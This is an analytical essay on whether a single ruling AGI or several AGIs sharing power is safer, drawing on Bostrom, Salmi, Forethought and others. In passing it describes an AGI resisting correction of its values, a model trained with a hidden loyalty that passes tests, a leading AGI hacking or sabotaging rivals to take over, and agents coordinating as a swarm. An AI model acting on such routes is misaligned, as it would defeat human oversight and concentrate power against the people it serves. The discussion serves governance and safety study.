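# One ruling AGI or several that must agree: concentrated power and shared control of infrastructure

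## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans do. A society that let AGIs make public decisions could leave those decisions to a single system, or share them among several systems that must negotiate with each other and with humans before taking any major action. People who favour sharing them usually argue that a ruinous plan is harder to carry out when somebody else has to agree to it.

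*A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence* (Salmi, 2022) makes this argument concrete in a thought experiment about AGIs as citizens. In it, a society with a single AGI could settle on a policy that consumes enormous resources and harms humans. A democratic group of AGIs would have to negotiate over the same policy because society would control the resources, which Salmi suggests could mean tight control of communication and electricity networks. This is a conjecture without a model or data, and Salmi concedes that an extremist group of AGIs might seize the networks anyway. It also combines bargaining among the systems with control of the electricity supply by someone other than the system that wants the electricity, though either could exist without the other.

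### The terms

AGI has no single accepted definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several competing ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its economic impact but is vague about which tasks count. Expert surveys ask about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a psychometric approach tests ten domains, including memory and perception. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly as intelligent as one median human, but notes that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are.

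Whether an AGI could rule depends partly on how capable it is. A machine about as capable as the median person could not run a country by intelligence alone, just as that person could not. It would have to run as many copies or control something that everyone else needs. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Salmi writes "AGI" throughout but expects humans to be less intelligent than the AGI, so his argument has to hold for superintelligent systems as well.

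A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The note labels all this speculative. It also allows that the holder might not use the advantage and might instead hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

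If the holder uses it fully, the result is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005; published in a philosophy journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

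A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, because people and values together would then act as one agency in his broad sense. A dozen AGIs that had converged on the same goals would therefore also be a singleton, so "singleton" and "several AGIs" are not opposites.

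The alternative to a single ruling AGI is therefore a group of AGIs of comparable power, none of which can impose its will on the rest. This condition is hard to secure. *Democracy and Artificial General Intelligence* (Kontio and Salmi, 2024), a follow-up to the 2022 article, lists "No AGI should be too powerful" as its first requirement but leaves open how to meet it.

The last term is harmful policy: a course of action that serves whoever decides on it and seriously damages others, for example by taking the energy, land or water they need. Malice is not required. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible, and which takes apart human infrastructure, and human bodies, for matter to enlarge its circuits. Whether a policy counts as harmful also depends on who decides. If the people who lose by a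 project had a real say and accepted the loss, the same project looks more like a sacrifice they chose to make. (A majority can still do terrible things to a minority, so a vote does not settle the matter.)

### Systems, controllers and owners of infrastructure

The number of AGIs depends on what one counts. One can count the systems that are running, or their controllers, meaning the persons, companies or states whose instructions they follow, if they follow any. One can also count the owners of the infrastructure: the power plants, the grid, the data centres and the communication lines. Each number can change without the others changing, and people who argue for several AGIs often establish one of these numbers and then draw conclusions about another.

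If one company runs a thousand copies of the same model, they count as a single centre of power, even if each copy is in charge of a different port, ministry or hospital. The copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they have the same blind spots. A vote among them on a bad plan gives little more information than asking one copy, although different tasks and memories may make the copies differ slightly over time. If some of them do vote no, the company can change the instructions for all thousand and hold the vote again.

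Salmi asked whether a million copies of one AGI would all have the right to vote. Kontio and Salmi repeated the question two years later but still didn't answer it. The question needs an answer because, if each system gets one vote, the AGI that copies itself fastest wins every election. Forethought addresses the same problem among countries and proposes fixing voting shares in advance, so that no member can take over a coalition by adding citizens, digital or biological.

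Systems can also be less separate than their designers intended. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu describes this year's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, hundreds of AI agents that should have worked independently found ways to communicate and began to act as a swarm. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* argues that the millions of models and agents already in use together amount to a distributed superintelligence. That may fairly describe their capabilities, but agents with no common aim can be enormously capable and still make no decisions together, so they are not yet a rival to a single ruling AGI.

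Controllers are easier to pin down, and Hibbard has a formula for them. Let D be the set of people whom an AI system serves, and let u_d be the value that person d puts on a given outcome. The system then ranks outcomes by

U = Σ c(d) · u_d, where the weights c(d) add up to 1.

In the design Hibbard prefers, D is all of humanity and everyone has the same weight, with an adjustment that favours the least satisfied. A company's system might instead weight people by the shares they own. At the extreme, D contains one person, whose weight is 1, and the system works for that person alone. The formula doesn't include the number of machines, so the system serves the same people whether it runs as one copy or a thousand.

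This is why some estimates of the danger count people rather than systems. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure is rough, since it rests on the author's gut estimates and a simple model that uses more of them as inputs. Most of the risk comes from scenarios involving heads of government. Scenarios involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too strong and has the means to stop it. Forethought expects that a privately built AGI would by default be controlled by the chief executive or through the company's governance, and considers de facto autocracy likely if the chief executive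 controls it.

Basu's main argument for several holders of power is really about controllers too. Atomic bombs have been weapons of actual war only once, he observes, at a time when the United States had a monopoly, and restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. The United States had more than one bomb in 1945. What it lacked was an opponent with bombs. (One case, from the end of a world war, is thin support for a general rule about AI.)

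Some systems might have no controller. The AGIs Salmi describes set their own goals, as human citizens do, and each makes its own decisions. If so, it makes sense to count systems, provided they are not copies of one another.

The remaining comparison is by infrastructure. If three companies whose boards dislike each other each train an AGI, in different ways and on different data, there are three systems and three controllers. But if all three AGIs draw their electricity from one grid and have no generators of their own, whoever runs the grid can switch off any of them. A public utility that runs the grid has an infrastructure veto over all three, which is the power to stop a policy by withholding a physical service it needs. If one of the three companies runs the grid, it can shut down both rivals within a day, so the three AGIs do not really share power.

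A single AGI can also be subject to shared control. Suppose it has no rivals, but its data centres need power from three independent utilities, and no two of them can supply enough. The AGI then has to satisfy all three, and this society may be better protected than one with several AGIs.

### Where the comparison comes from

In an even-handed note on singletons, Bostrom argues that they can solve coordination problems that independent powers may fail to solve, especially dangerous arms races. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

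In a book first published in 2014, Hibbard asked whether there should be one superintelligent AI or several, and called the choice "a real dilemma". He argued that interactions among several systems would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help humans rather than harm them. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, which people would be tempted to abuse. His own design is collectivist, which he admits fits poorly with his somewhat libertarian instincts, and he doubted that competing nations and corporations would agree on one system even if one were better. He saw a possible middle way in which several systems might negotiate a common set of values to act on. By Bostrom's definition, those systems would then be close to forming a singleton.

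The question came back in 2026 under new names, including "AI monotheism", a future in which one AGI controls everything, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate. The argument behind these labels is that a world of many AIs is more likely, partly because weaker systems can form a coalition against a leader. It does not settle whether that world is also safer.

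The technologist Ramez Naam contrasts two futures. In a "Singleton" future, safety depends on trustworthy people being the first to build one ultra-powerful AI and designing it flawlessly. In a "Plural" future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and the many users and systems keep each other in check. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He prefers several competing companies to one laboratory, and would add models that anyone can download. When asked what would change his mind, he said it would be coming to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

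That is a candid answer, and it shows where the disagreement lies, since many who worry about AI believe exactly that. His Singleton is also narrower than Bostrom's, so his objections to one all-powerful machine don't obviously apply to a democratic world republic.

A different objection is that humans may not be among the parties. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* says it is hard to tell whether one AI would come to dominate, then supposes that several AIs coexist and enforce property rights among themselves. Human societies also have the rule of law, but it protects animals only as far as humans choose. If this is right, a balance of power among AGIs protects humans only where humans hold something the AGIs need, or where some of the AGIs care about humans. Salmi would presumably point to the power grid as something the AGIs need.

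### Forty gigawatts out of a hundred

In one example, a region's power plants can deliver at most 100 gigawatts at any moment. An AI system proposes a computing project that would draw 40 gigawatts around the clock. That would leave at most 60 for everyone else, who already use more than that, so homes and hospitals would go short.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. An American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so a steady gigawatt can supply a little over 800,000 such homes. The project would use as much electricity as about 33 million of them. Hospitals have backup generators, but those need regular fuel deliveries.

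Salmi remarks that a computer has no interest in electricity beyond its needs. The example would be far-fetched if those needs were fixed, but a large computing project can use more power to run more chips and finish more of the work. The system in the example and the people on the other end of the line both have a use for the same 40 gigawatts, even if the system doesn't hate anyone or want electricity for its own sake.

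If an AGI rules the region alone and runs the grid, it can power the project without anyone else's consent. If it is one of several AGIs, the others may want the electricity for their own purposes, or may answer to people who would lose it. If someone else runs the grid, the project depends on that operator to supply electricity, however many AGIs the region has.

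## What a single ruling AGI can do, and what happens when it is wrong

In the region with 100 gigawatts, an AGI that rules alone and runs the grid compares the possible uses of the electricity and picks the one that scores best by its own goals, which is its computing project. It sends 40 gigawatts to the new data centres without asking for consent, because nobody else has authority over the power plants. A year later it looks at the results and decides whether to continue, expand or stop.

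A government goes through similar steps, but other people can slow or block them. The finance ministry disputes the costs, and parliament votes. Engineers and officials carry out the plan slowly, and some of them refuse. Auditors, courts, newspapers and voters, who didn't write the plan, then judge the result. This process can be frustrating, and permission to build a power line can take ten years. A ruler who removes it avoids the delay but also loses the people who might have objected that the hospitals would go short.

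### The case for one ruler

Some dangers exist because nobody is in charge. *What is a Singleton?* mentions one of them, arms races, in passing. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fuller argument, though it is about world governance in general, not rule by an AGI. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

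Nuclear weapons could have been far more dangerous if they had been easy to make. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. Secrecy would eventually have failed, since any bright physics student could have worked out the method. Governments would then have had to confiscate glass and batteries and raid homes, and extortionists, nihilists and curious people would still have destroyed many cities.

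The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

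A single ruling AGI could end the first two features of that condition. It could watch everyone in order to stop individuals. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

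Fear can lead states and other large powers to attack each other. Suppose two AGIs each control an arsenal, and whichever strikes first can disarm the other. Each values lasting peace at 100, striking first at 90 and being struck at 0. If one AGI thinks the other will attack with probability q, then waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q) to it. This falls below 90 once q exceeds 10%, so even a modest suspicion is enough to make either AGI attack, although both prefer peace. Each also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which is a reason to raise q. These values are invented, but Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create such a "safe first strike". A single ruling AGI has no rival to fear, so it doesn't have this reason to attack.

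Many people giving in to a small temptation can cause the same kind of disaster. Bostrom imagines a technology that saves each user a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world uses it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, it would take a saving of 2% to tempt them, so the change would prevent disaster only if the technology saved between 1% and 2%. A ruler able to enforce a ban everywhere could ban the technology.

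Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence that the powers may fail to agree among themselves. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them, and scrapping most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A new technology might leave much less time to reach agreement.

This is a good argument for a world authority with a few strong powers, but a weaker one for a ruler that decides everything. Bostrom asks for the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone rejects and to settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. He adds that this need not include making states cooperate on anything else. A weapons inspectorate with enough force behind it might suffice, and it would not decide who gets 40 gigawatts. But an authority strong enough to disarm every state could probably take over the grid as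 well. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The argument also does not cover the period before the AGI is finished, when rivals who expect to live permanently under somebody else's AGI have a strong reason to attack.

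### Mistakes that the ruler cannot see

A ruling AGI can correct many of its own mistakes. If it overestimates how much fuel hospital generators have, it will learn of the error soon after they run out, and it will restore power if it wants the hospitals open. A superintelligent ruler would probably make fewer such mistakes than any government has.

It is harder to see how the AGI could correct a mistake in its values. Suppose it values the computing project at 10 points. People would put the harm from the blackouts at 15 points, but the AGI gives their losses only a fifth of that weight, so it counts 3. It expects a gain of 7 points and goes ahead. After a year it checks the results against the same goals and finds a gain of 7. People would count a net loss of 5 points, but the AGI could not discover this mistake by measuring more carefully, and it may well conclude that the region needs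 a second project.

Protests may not help, because the AGI has already counted the protesters' losses and found them small. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting its values, because it would then cancel the project, which its present values count as a loss of 7 points.

Designers could try to make the AGI unsure of its own weights, so that it treats an angry crowd as evidence that a fifth is too low. People could then correct the AGI from outside again, as long as it keeps listening and the designers built in this uncertainty correctly.

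Bostrom sees the same weakness in world government. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captures it, the result could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Independent countries run such experiments without meaning to. When one of them adopts a ruinous farm policy, the full shops in neighbouring countries are evidence against it, but under a single ruler there may be no neighbouring countries to compare with.

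### How long a harmful policy lasts

The cost of having no corrector depends on time. Let p be the chance, in any given year, that somebody reverses a harmful policy. If p stays the same from year to year, the policy lasts on average

1/p years.

A policy with a 20% chance of reversal each year lasts five years on average. Some policies last much longer, since the chance that one is still in force after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance of reversal.

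| Chance of reversal each year | Average duration | Chance of still being in force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 1% |
| 5% | 20 years | 36% |
| 1% | 100 years | 82% |
| 0% | as long as the ruler lasts | 100%, if the ruler lasts |

If the policy does the same damage every year, the expected total is that yearly damage divided by p, the yearly chance of reversal. Cutting that chance from 20% to 1% raises the expected total as much as making the policy twenty times more harmful each year. The case in the last row used to have a natural limit, because dictators die and their successors sometimes change course, but an AGI that can copy itself to new hardware does not have to die of old age.

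A defender of the single ruler can reply that a superintelligence would rarely adopt a harmful policy. Suppose a divided government without such a policy has a 10% chance of adopting one each year, and a 20% chance each year of reversing it once it is in force. In the long run, that government spends a third of its time under a harmful policy. Suppose a ruling AGI has only a 1% chance of adopting one each year but never reverses it. For about 40 years, the AGI is less likely than the divided government to have a harmful policy in force. After that it is more likely to, and the gap keeps growing. The AGI's expected total of years under a harmful policy stays lower for roughly 80 years.

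So in the long run, whether anyone can correct a ruler's errors becomes more important than how rarely it makes them. These percentages are made up, and real ones would change over time. A policy can also become harder to reverse the longer it runs, as people's careers and new power lines come to depend on it.

The calculation also holds only if the harm can be reversed. If a policy kills most of the population in its first year, a 20% chance of repeal in the second does little to limit the harm. The case for a singleton is strongest here, because Bostrom's black balls do this kind of damage and a sole ruler might prevent them. But an AGI with bad values could also do irreversible damage, and nobody would be in a position to stop it.

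### One AGI under human control

An obvious way to protect against the AGI's mistakes is to make it obey people. If it misjudges the value of hospitals, its controller can order it to stop, and p is no longer zero. But obedience doesn't protect anyone against the controller's own mistakes, so someone must be able to correct the controller too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seized power have always needed others to cooperate. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and run the ministries, and workers to produce what the state lives on. Even without a vote, these people can check a dictator's power by deserting, striking, working slowly or leaking plans. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within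 days.

AI that can do these people's work removes the need for their consent. Robots and drones replace the soldiers, and software replaces the tax office. An order that once had to pass through thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, goes instead to machines that will carry it out if their developers trained them to obey.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could use this. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that is loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that behaves normally in tests and later acts for that person, perhaps after the army has adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could see coming. The first way needs no secrecy, and might look like ordinary modernisation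 until somebody gives an illegal order.

The person who takes power this way may lose it to the AI. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters have to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use humans to check it. If so, the officers and officials who might have stopped the dictator were also the people who might have noticed that the AI was misaligned.

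### Whether secure power improves a ruler

If the AGI does obey, and one person or a small group controls it permanently, some people expect a terrible outcome. Others are cautiously optimistic because they think people improve under good conditions and no conditions could be better than these.

The pessimistic case begins with Leopold II. As king of the Belgians, he treated his subjects well enough, but in the Congo, which he also ruled and where nobody could hold him to account, his regime killed people on an enormous scale for rubber. The same man ruled both, so the difference seems to lie in how much power he had over each people. Pessimists add that an obedient AGI would flatter its master, who would refuse to have one that second-guessed him, and that a ruler who means well can still force a religion or an ideology on everyone.

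Optimists answer that no ruler in history has been secure. Kings and dictators who lost power risked death, often along with their families, and fear made them cruel. Greed caused much of the remaining cruelty, as it did in Leopold's pursuit of rubber. Bad information also did enormous damage. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production in the Ryazan region, slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed, and killed himself. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear and no need to take wealth from others, and could find out the truth by asking. They add that most people wish others somewhat more good than ill, that such a ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and that he would have centuries to grow wiser.

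Leopold had more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians, but he also had more to gain from abusing them. He is therefore weak evidence about the effects of power, because the comparison can't separate the two. An AGI would do people's work, which would remove a ruler's motive to abuse them for gain but also one reason to keep them alive. Pessimists point to Native Americans, whose land the early United States wanted and whose labour it did not need. A ruler with a superintelligence might have land to spare, though he might also want to use all of it.

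The claim about bad information has a larger flaw, which is that a ruler can reject accurate information. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. An honest AGI adviser would help only while the ruler wanted honesty. Optimists reply that ordering a machine to soften the truth is a deliberate act, harder to forget than ordinary self-deception. That may be so, but nobody could make the ruler withdraw the order.

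The idea that comfort improves people also has a problem. Much decent behaviour comes from living among others of similar power, who can refuse to cooperate or end a friendship. An absolute ruler can ignore all of them. He may still become kinder, as some rich and secure people do, but those people were still subject to the law. Optimists concede that such a ruler cannot be studied. Their estimate of a 90–99% chance of good results is a judgement about human nature. It leaves a 1–10% chance of worse results, including horrible ones, which is a very large risk when nobody can reverse the ruler's decisions.

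The two sides are closer than they appear. Both would prefer that nobody built such an AGI, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders. The optimists' case also requires a ruler with no rivals, while one of the pessimists' main worries is that several overlords would compete until those who care least about ordinary people won. They disagree mainly about the alternative of giving powerful AI to almost everyone. Pessimists about rulers expect defences to keep up, so that if someone makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI finds a cure. Optimists about rulers answer that an attacker needs only one type of weapon that works, so defenders would have to succeed against every type. Who is right depends on which technologies are left in Bostrom's urn, and nobody knows that.

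### One Western project, or a world government

Governments face the more modest choice of whether to merge the West's AGI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also says that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

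A merger would end the race among Western companies. Forethought expects the benefit to be limited, since regulation could also slow a race and competition sometimes rewards safer products. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the dangerous point between human-level AI and superintelligence. But it might also prompt China to centralise and speed up, while bureaucracy slowed the American project.

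It is also unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project has fewer systems to defend against theft of the model's weights, and closer access to government protection. But it is a more tempting target, and it could grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined.

A single project's effect on power is easier to predict. No competitor has both the expertise to spot a secret loyalty and a reason to expose it. The project has less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else falls further behind. It also works more closely with the American government, which leaves fewer independent centres of power. Designers could add safeguards, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But these would depend on policy, whereas a company with competitors must sell good products to survive.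 Forethought found no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own safeguards.

The conclusion depends a good deal on how likely one thinks AI systems are to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many others give. Someone who puts it at 50%, and believes that one careful project would cut it sharply, could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour centralising. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several, so a single project open to outside scrutiny could be safer than three secretive ones.

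If the intelligence explosion is large enough, choosing among AGI projects may amount to choosing a world government. Somebody has to decide what the first AGI is trained to obey, and the project's governing board is the obvious candidate. If that AGI soon leads to a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage, the board will end up governing the world, although it was set up to manage a research project.

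For this case, Forethought makes some weakly held recommendations. The project should belong to several governments rather than to one government or a company, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The members should be democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give that much power to a global vote. Democracies are also recommended because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Countries left outside should get large benefits and believable assurances about their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project.

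Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from there to all of humanity is less than a hundredfold. The first step surely matters more, but a headcount is a poor measure of how many different interests are represented. The people left out by a coalition of rich democracies would have a lot in common, including a history of exclusion.

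The recommendation most relevant to reversal is to make the whole arrangement temporary. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under interim rules that its members had agreed to renegotiate. An AGI project could do the same by setting a binding date on which its governments must draw up new rules, by then with the help of much better AI. Even a world government would then have a set date to correct its mistakes. But by that date the board may control the strongest AI in the world, so the other parties would need a way to hold it to the agreement.

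## How one system pulls ahead, and how rivals can stop it

An agreement binds the owner of the strongest AGI only if the other parties can enforce it. If that AGI can defeat all the others combined, they can't enforce it, and the society has a single ruler despite any agreement. Several AGIs can therefore share power only while the leader's advantage stays below that point.

### How a head start grows

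Suppose every AGI improves along the same path and doubles in strength every T months, and the leader started L months before its rivals. Each rival is always where the leader was L months earlier. The leader is therefore stronger than each of them by whatever factor it grew in that time:

2^(L/T)

If strengths simply add up, the leader can beat n equal rivals combined only when this ratio exceeds n.

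If strength doubles every four months, a system with a four-month lead is twice as strong as each rival. Two rivals together can match it, and three can beat it. If strength doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 16 times as strong as each rival, and it can beat fifteen of them together.

| Doubling time | Strength relative to each rival, with a four-month lead | Equal rivals it can beat at once |
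|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1 |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1 |
| 2 months | 4 times | 3 |
| 1 month | 16 times | 15 |
| 1 week | about 170,000 times | about 170,000 |

The ratio of the leader's strength to a rival's stays constant only if growth stays exponential. If each improvement makes the next one harder, strength might grow only with the square of the time since the start. After eight months, the leader would be (8/4)² = 4 times as strong as a rival that began four months later. After forty months, it would be only (40/36)² = 1.2 times as strong, so the rival would nearly have caught up without any special effort. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the ratio grows, and a lead of days might be enough for one system to pull ahead.

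Older predictions of a takeover within hours assumed that an AGI would think at the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, and training a successor takes three to six months, so a four-month head start amounts to about one generation of models. Returns also seem to diminish, since each reduction in a model's error takes a multiple of the computing power that the previous one took. This is weak evidence, because nobody has observed an AGI improving itself. An AGI that learned on the job, as people do, could improve without waiting for the next training run, though it would still need chips and electricity.

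### From capability to power

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leading AGI has to turn its capability into control over its rivals before they catch up. Being 16 times as good at research as they are does not by itself give it more power plants or command of any soldiers. Among humans, intelligence and political power are only loosely correlated.

That deadline rules out most ordinary routes. Elections happen every few years, and earning enough money to buy the world's computing power would probably take longer than a few months. Sabotage is faster. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of superintelligence and the rivalry between the United States and China, describes a side with a large lead interfering with its adversaries' AI development while it builds an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The leading side could delay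 a rival, and so extend its lead, by breaking into the rival's computers and deleting its models, or by planting small errors in the code that look like ordinary bugs.

Success would depend on whether attack is easier than defence. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, explains why small budgets favour attackers in cyber conflict. If a rival's software has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is 1%. A defender that repairs 95 of the flaws will stop this attacker 95% of the time. But an attacker that finds ten flaws needs only one to work, and the chance that the defender has repaired all ten is about 58%. Large budgets can shift the balance towards defence, but only if the defender finds nearly every flaw.

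Forethought acknowledges that a leader that gained a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* considers it unlikely that several groups would each hold such an advantage in turn without one of them using it to secure lasting influence.

The leading AGI may be able to pull ahead without attacking its rivals. Larger companies and empires can usually grow faster, until their own departments and provinces start working against each other. An AGI made of loyal copies might have much less internal conflict, and so keep growing for longer. It could also take resources that nobody owns yet. If it reached other star systems first and kept its rivals on Earth, it would end up with nearly all resources, even if the rivals survived.

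### Alliances against the leader

The main argument for expecting several AGIs to last is that the weaker ones would join forces. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, more land brings more science and soldiers, which bring more land. Against computer opponents, a good player keeps growing this way until victory is almost certain. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against whoever is strongest, so long games tend to settle into two blocs of about equal strength. AGIs that reasoned the same way could together contain a leader that could defeat any one of them individually.

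Games make this argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because players can talk instantly and care only about winning. Real states misread each other and often have other concerns.

Balancing fails when the leader's ratio exceeds the number of rivals, but it can also fail well below that. Suppose a leader has a strength of 2 and three rivals have a strength of 1 each. Together the rivals outweigh the leader by 3 to 2. If one stays out, hoping the other two will oppose the leader without its help, the sides are tied at 2 to 2. If the leader wins one over by promising it a share, the leader's side is ahead by 3 to 2. The defector has reason to doubt that the leader will keep its promise once the other two are gone, but it may accept the offer if it expects the leader to win anyway.

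Rivals also have to know about a leading system before they can ally against it, and its developer can keep it in-house. The leader can avoid facing a coalition by attacking each rival before they agree to form one. An alliance may be weaker than the sum of its members. If ten AGIs run on software with the same unrepaired flaw, an attack that exploits it defeats all ten. And the AGIs' controllers may forbid the alliance. An American company, for example, might not let its AGI join a Chinese one against an American competitor.

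States without AGIs of their own could try to restrain a leader. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses MAIM, a proposal by Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang that relies on great powers threatening to attack each other's AI projects. The paper recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. IAPS expects China to monitor American AI development closely and skillfully, which makes a secret lead harder to keep but also makes the threat of attack more credible.

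Safeguards against takeover, such as secure networks and good defences against biological weapons, make it harder for a misaligned AGI to seize control, but also harder for an aligned AGI to disarm misaligned rivals. Better safeguards therefore make it more likely that many AGIs will coexist, including some dangerous ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one ranks the danger of a single misaligned AGI in control against the danger of a group of aligned and misaligned AGIs.

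Someone who fears a singleton above all should want companies to keep racing even if they cannot win, because a close second gives the winner less time to turn its lead into power. But a close race also gives each company less time to check whether its AGI is safe.

### When timing matters more than strength

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave strength out of their basic model and count only time. Two power-seeking AGIs take equally long to become able to act. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the other prepares a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready, while a finished defence stops all later attacks. The two don't bargain. One AGI ends up alone if

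A < L + D,

where A is the time needed to prepare an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defence, and L again the leader's head start.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 25 and survives. A rival that is 60 days behind is too late, even if its defence takes no time. The time an AGI needs to become capable of attacking cancels out because both systems need it. Slow development therefore protects the rival only if it also shortens the lag or lengthens the attack.

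In one of the draft's examples, someone who is fairly confident that the lag will be months, while attack and defence take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. The probabilities are illustrative, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that defence is slower than attack and that lags are long.

This model is much worse for the rivals than the doubling model, in which a leader with a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time cannot beat even two rivals. Here, the same lead wins unless the attack takes more than four months to prepare. The results differ because this model assumes that an attack by a slightly more advanced system completely destroys its target. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the odds of success might instead depend on relative capability, which would make the two models' results more similar.

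They then let the leader choose. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

p · u(win) + (1 − p) · u(fail) > u(no attack),

where u is the value it puts on each outcome. Say it values winning at 100 and leaving the rival alone at 60. If a failed attack still leaves it with 50, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If the others would punish a failed attack so severely that it is worth −100, the chance has to be above 80%. The general result is that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

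Allowing the weaker AGI to attack as well changes little, because the leader would probably strike first. Uncertainty about who is ahead favours defence, because an AGI has to allow for an attack from a more advanced rival. Having many rivals also favours defence, because an AGI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every one of them. With an independent 92% chance against each, it would have a 66% chance of defeating all five rivals, or a 43% chance of defeating all ten. But adding rivals hardly helps if one attack works against all of them.

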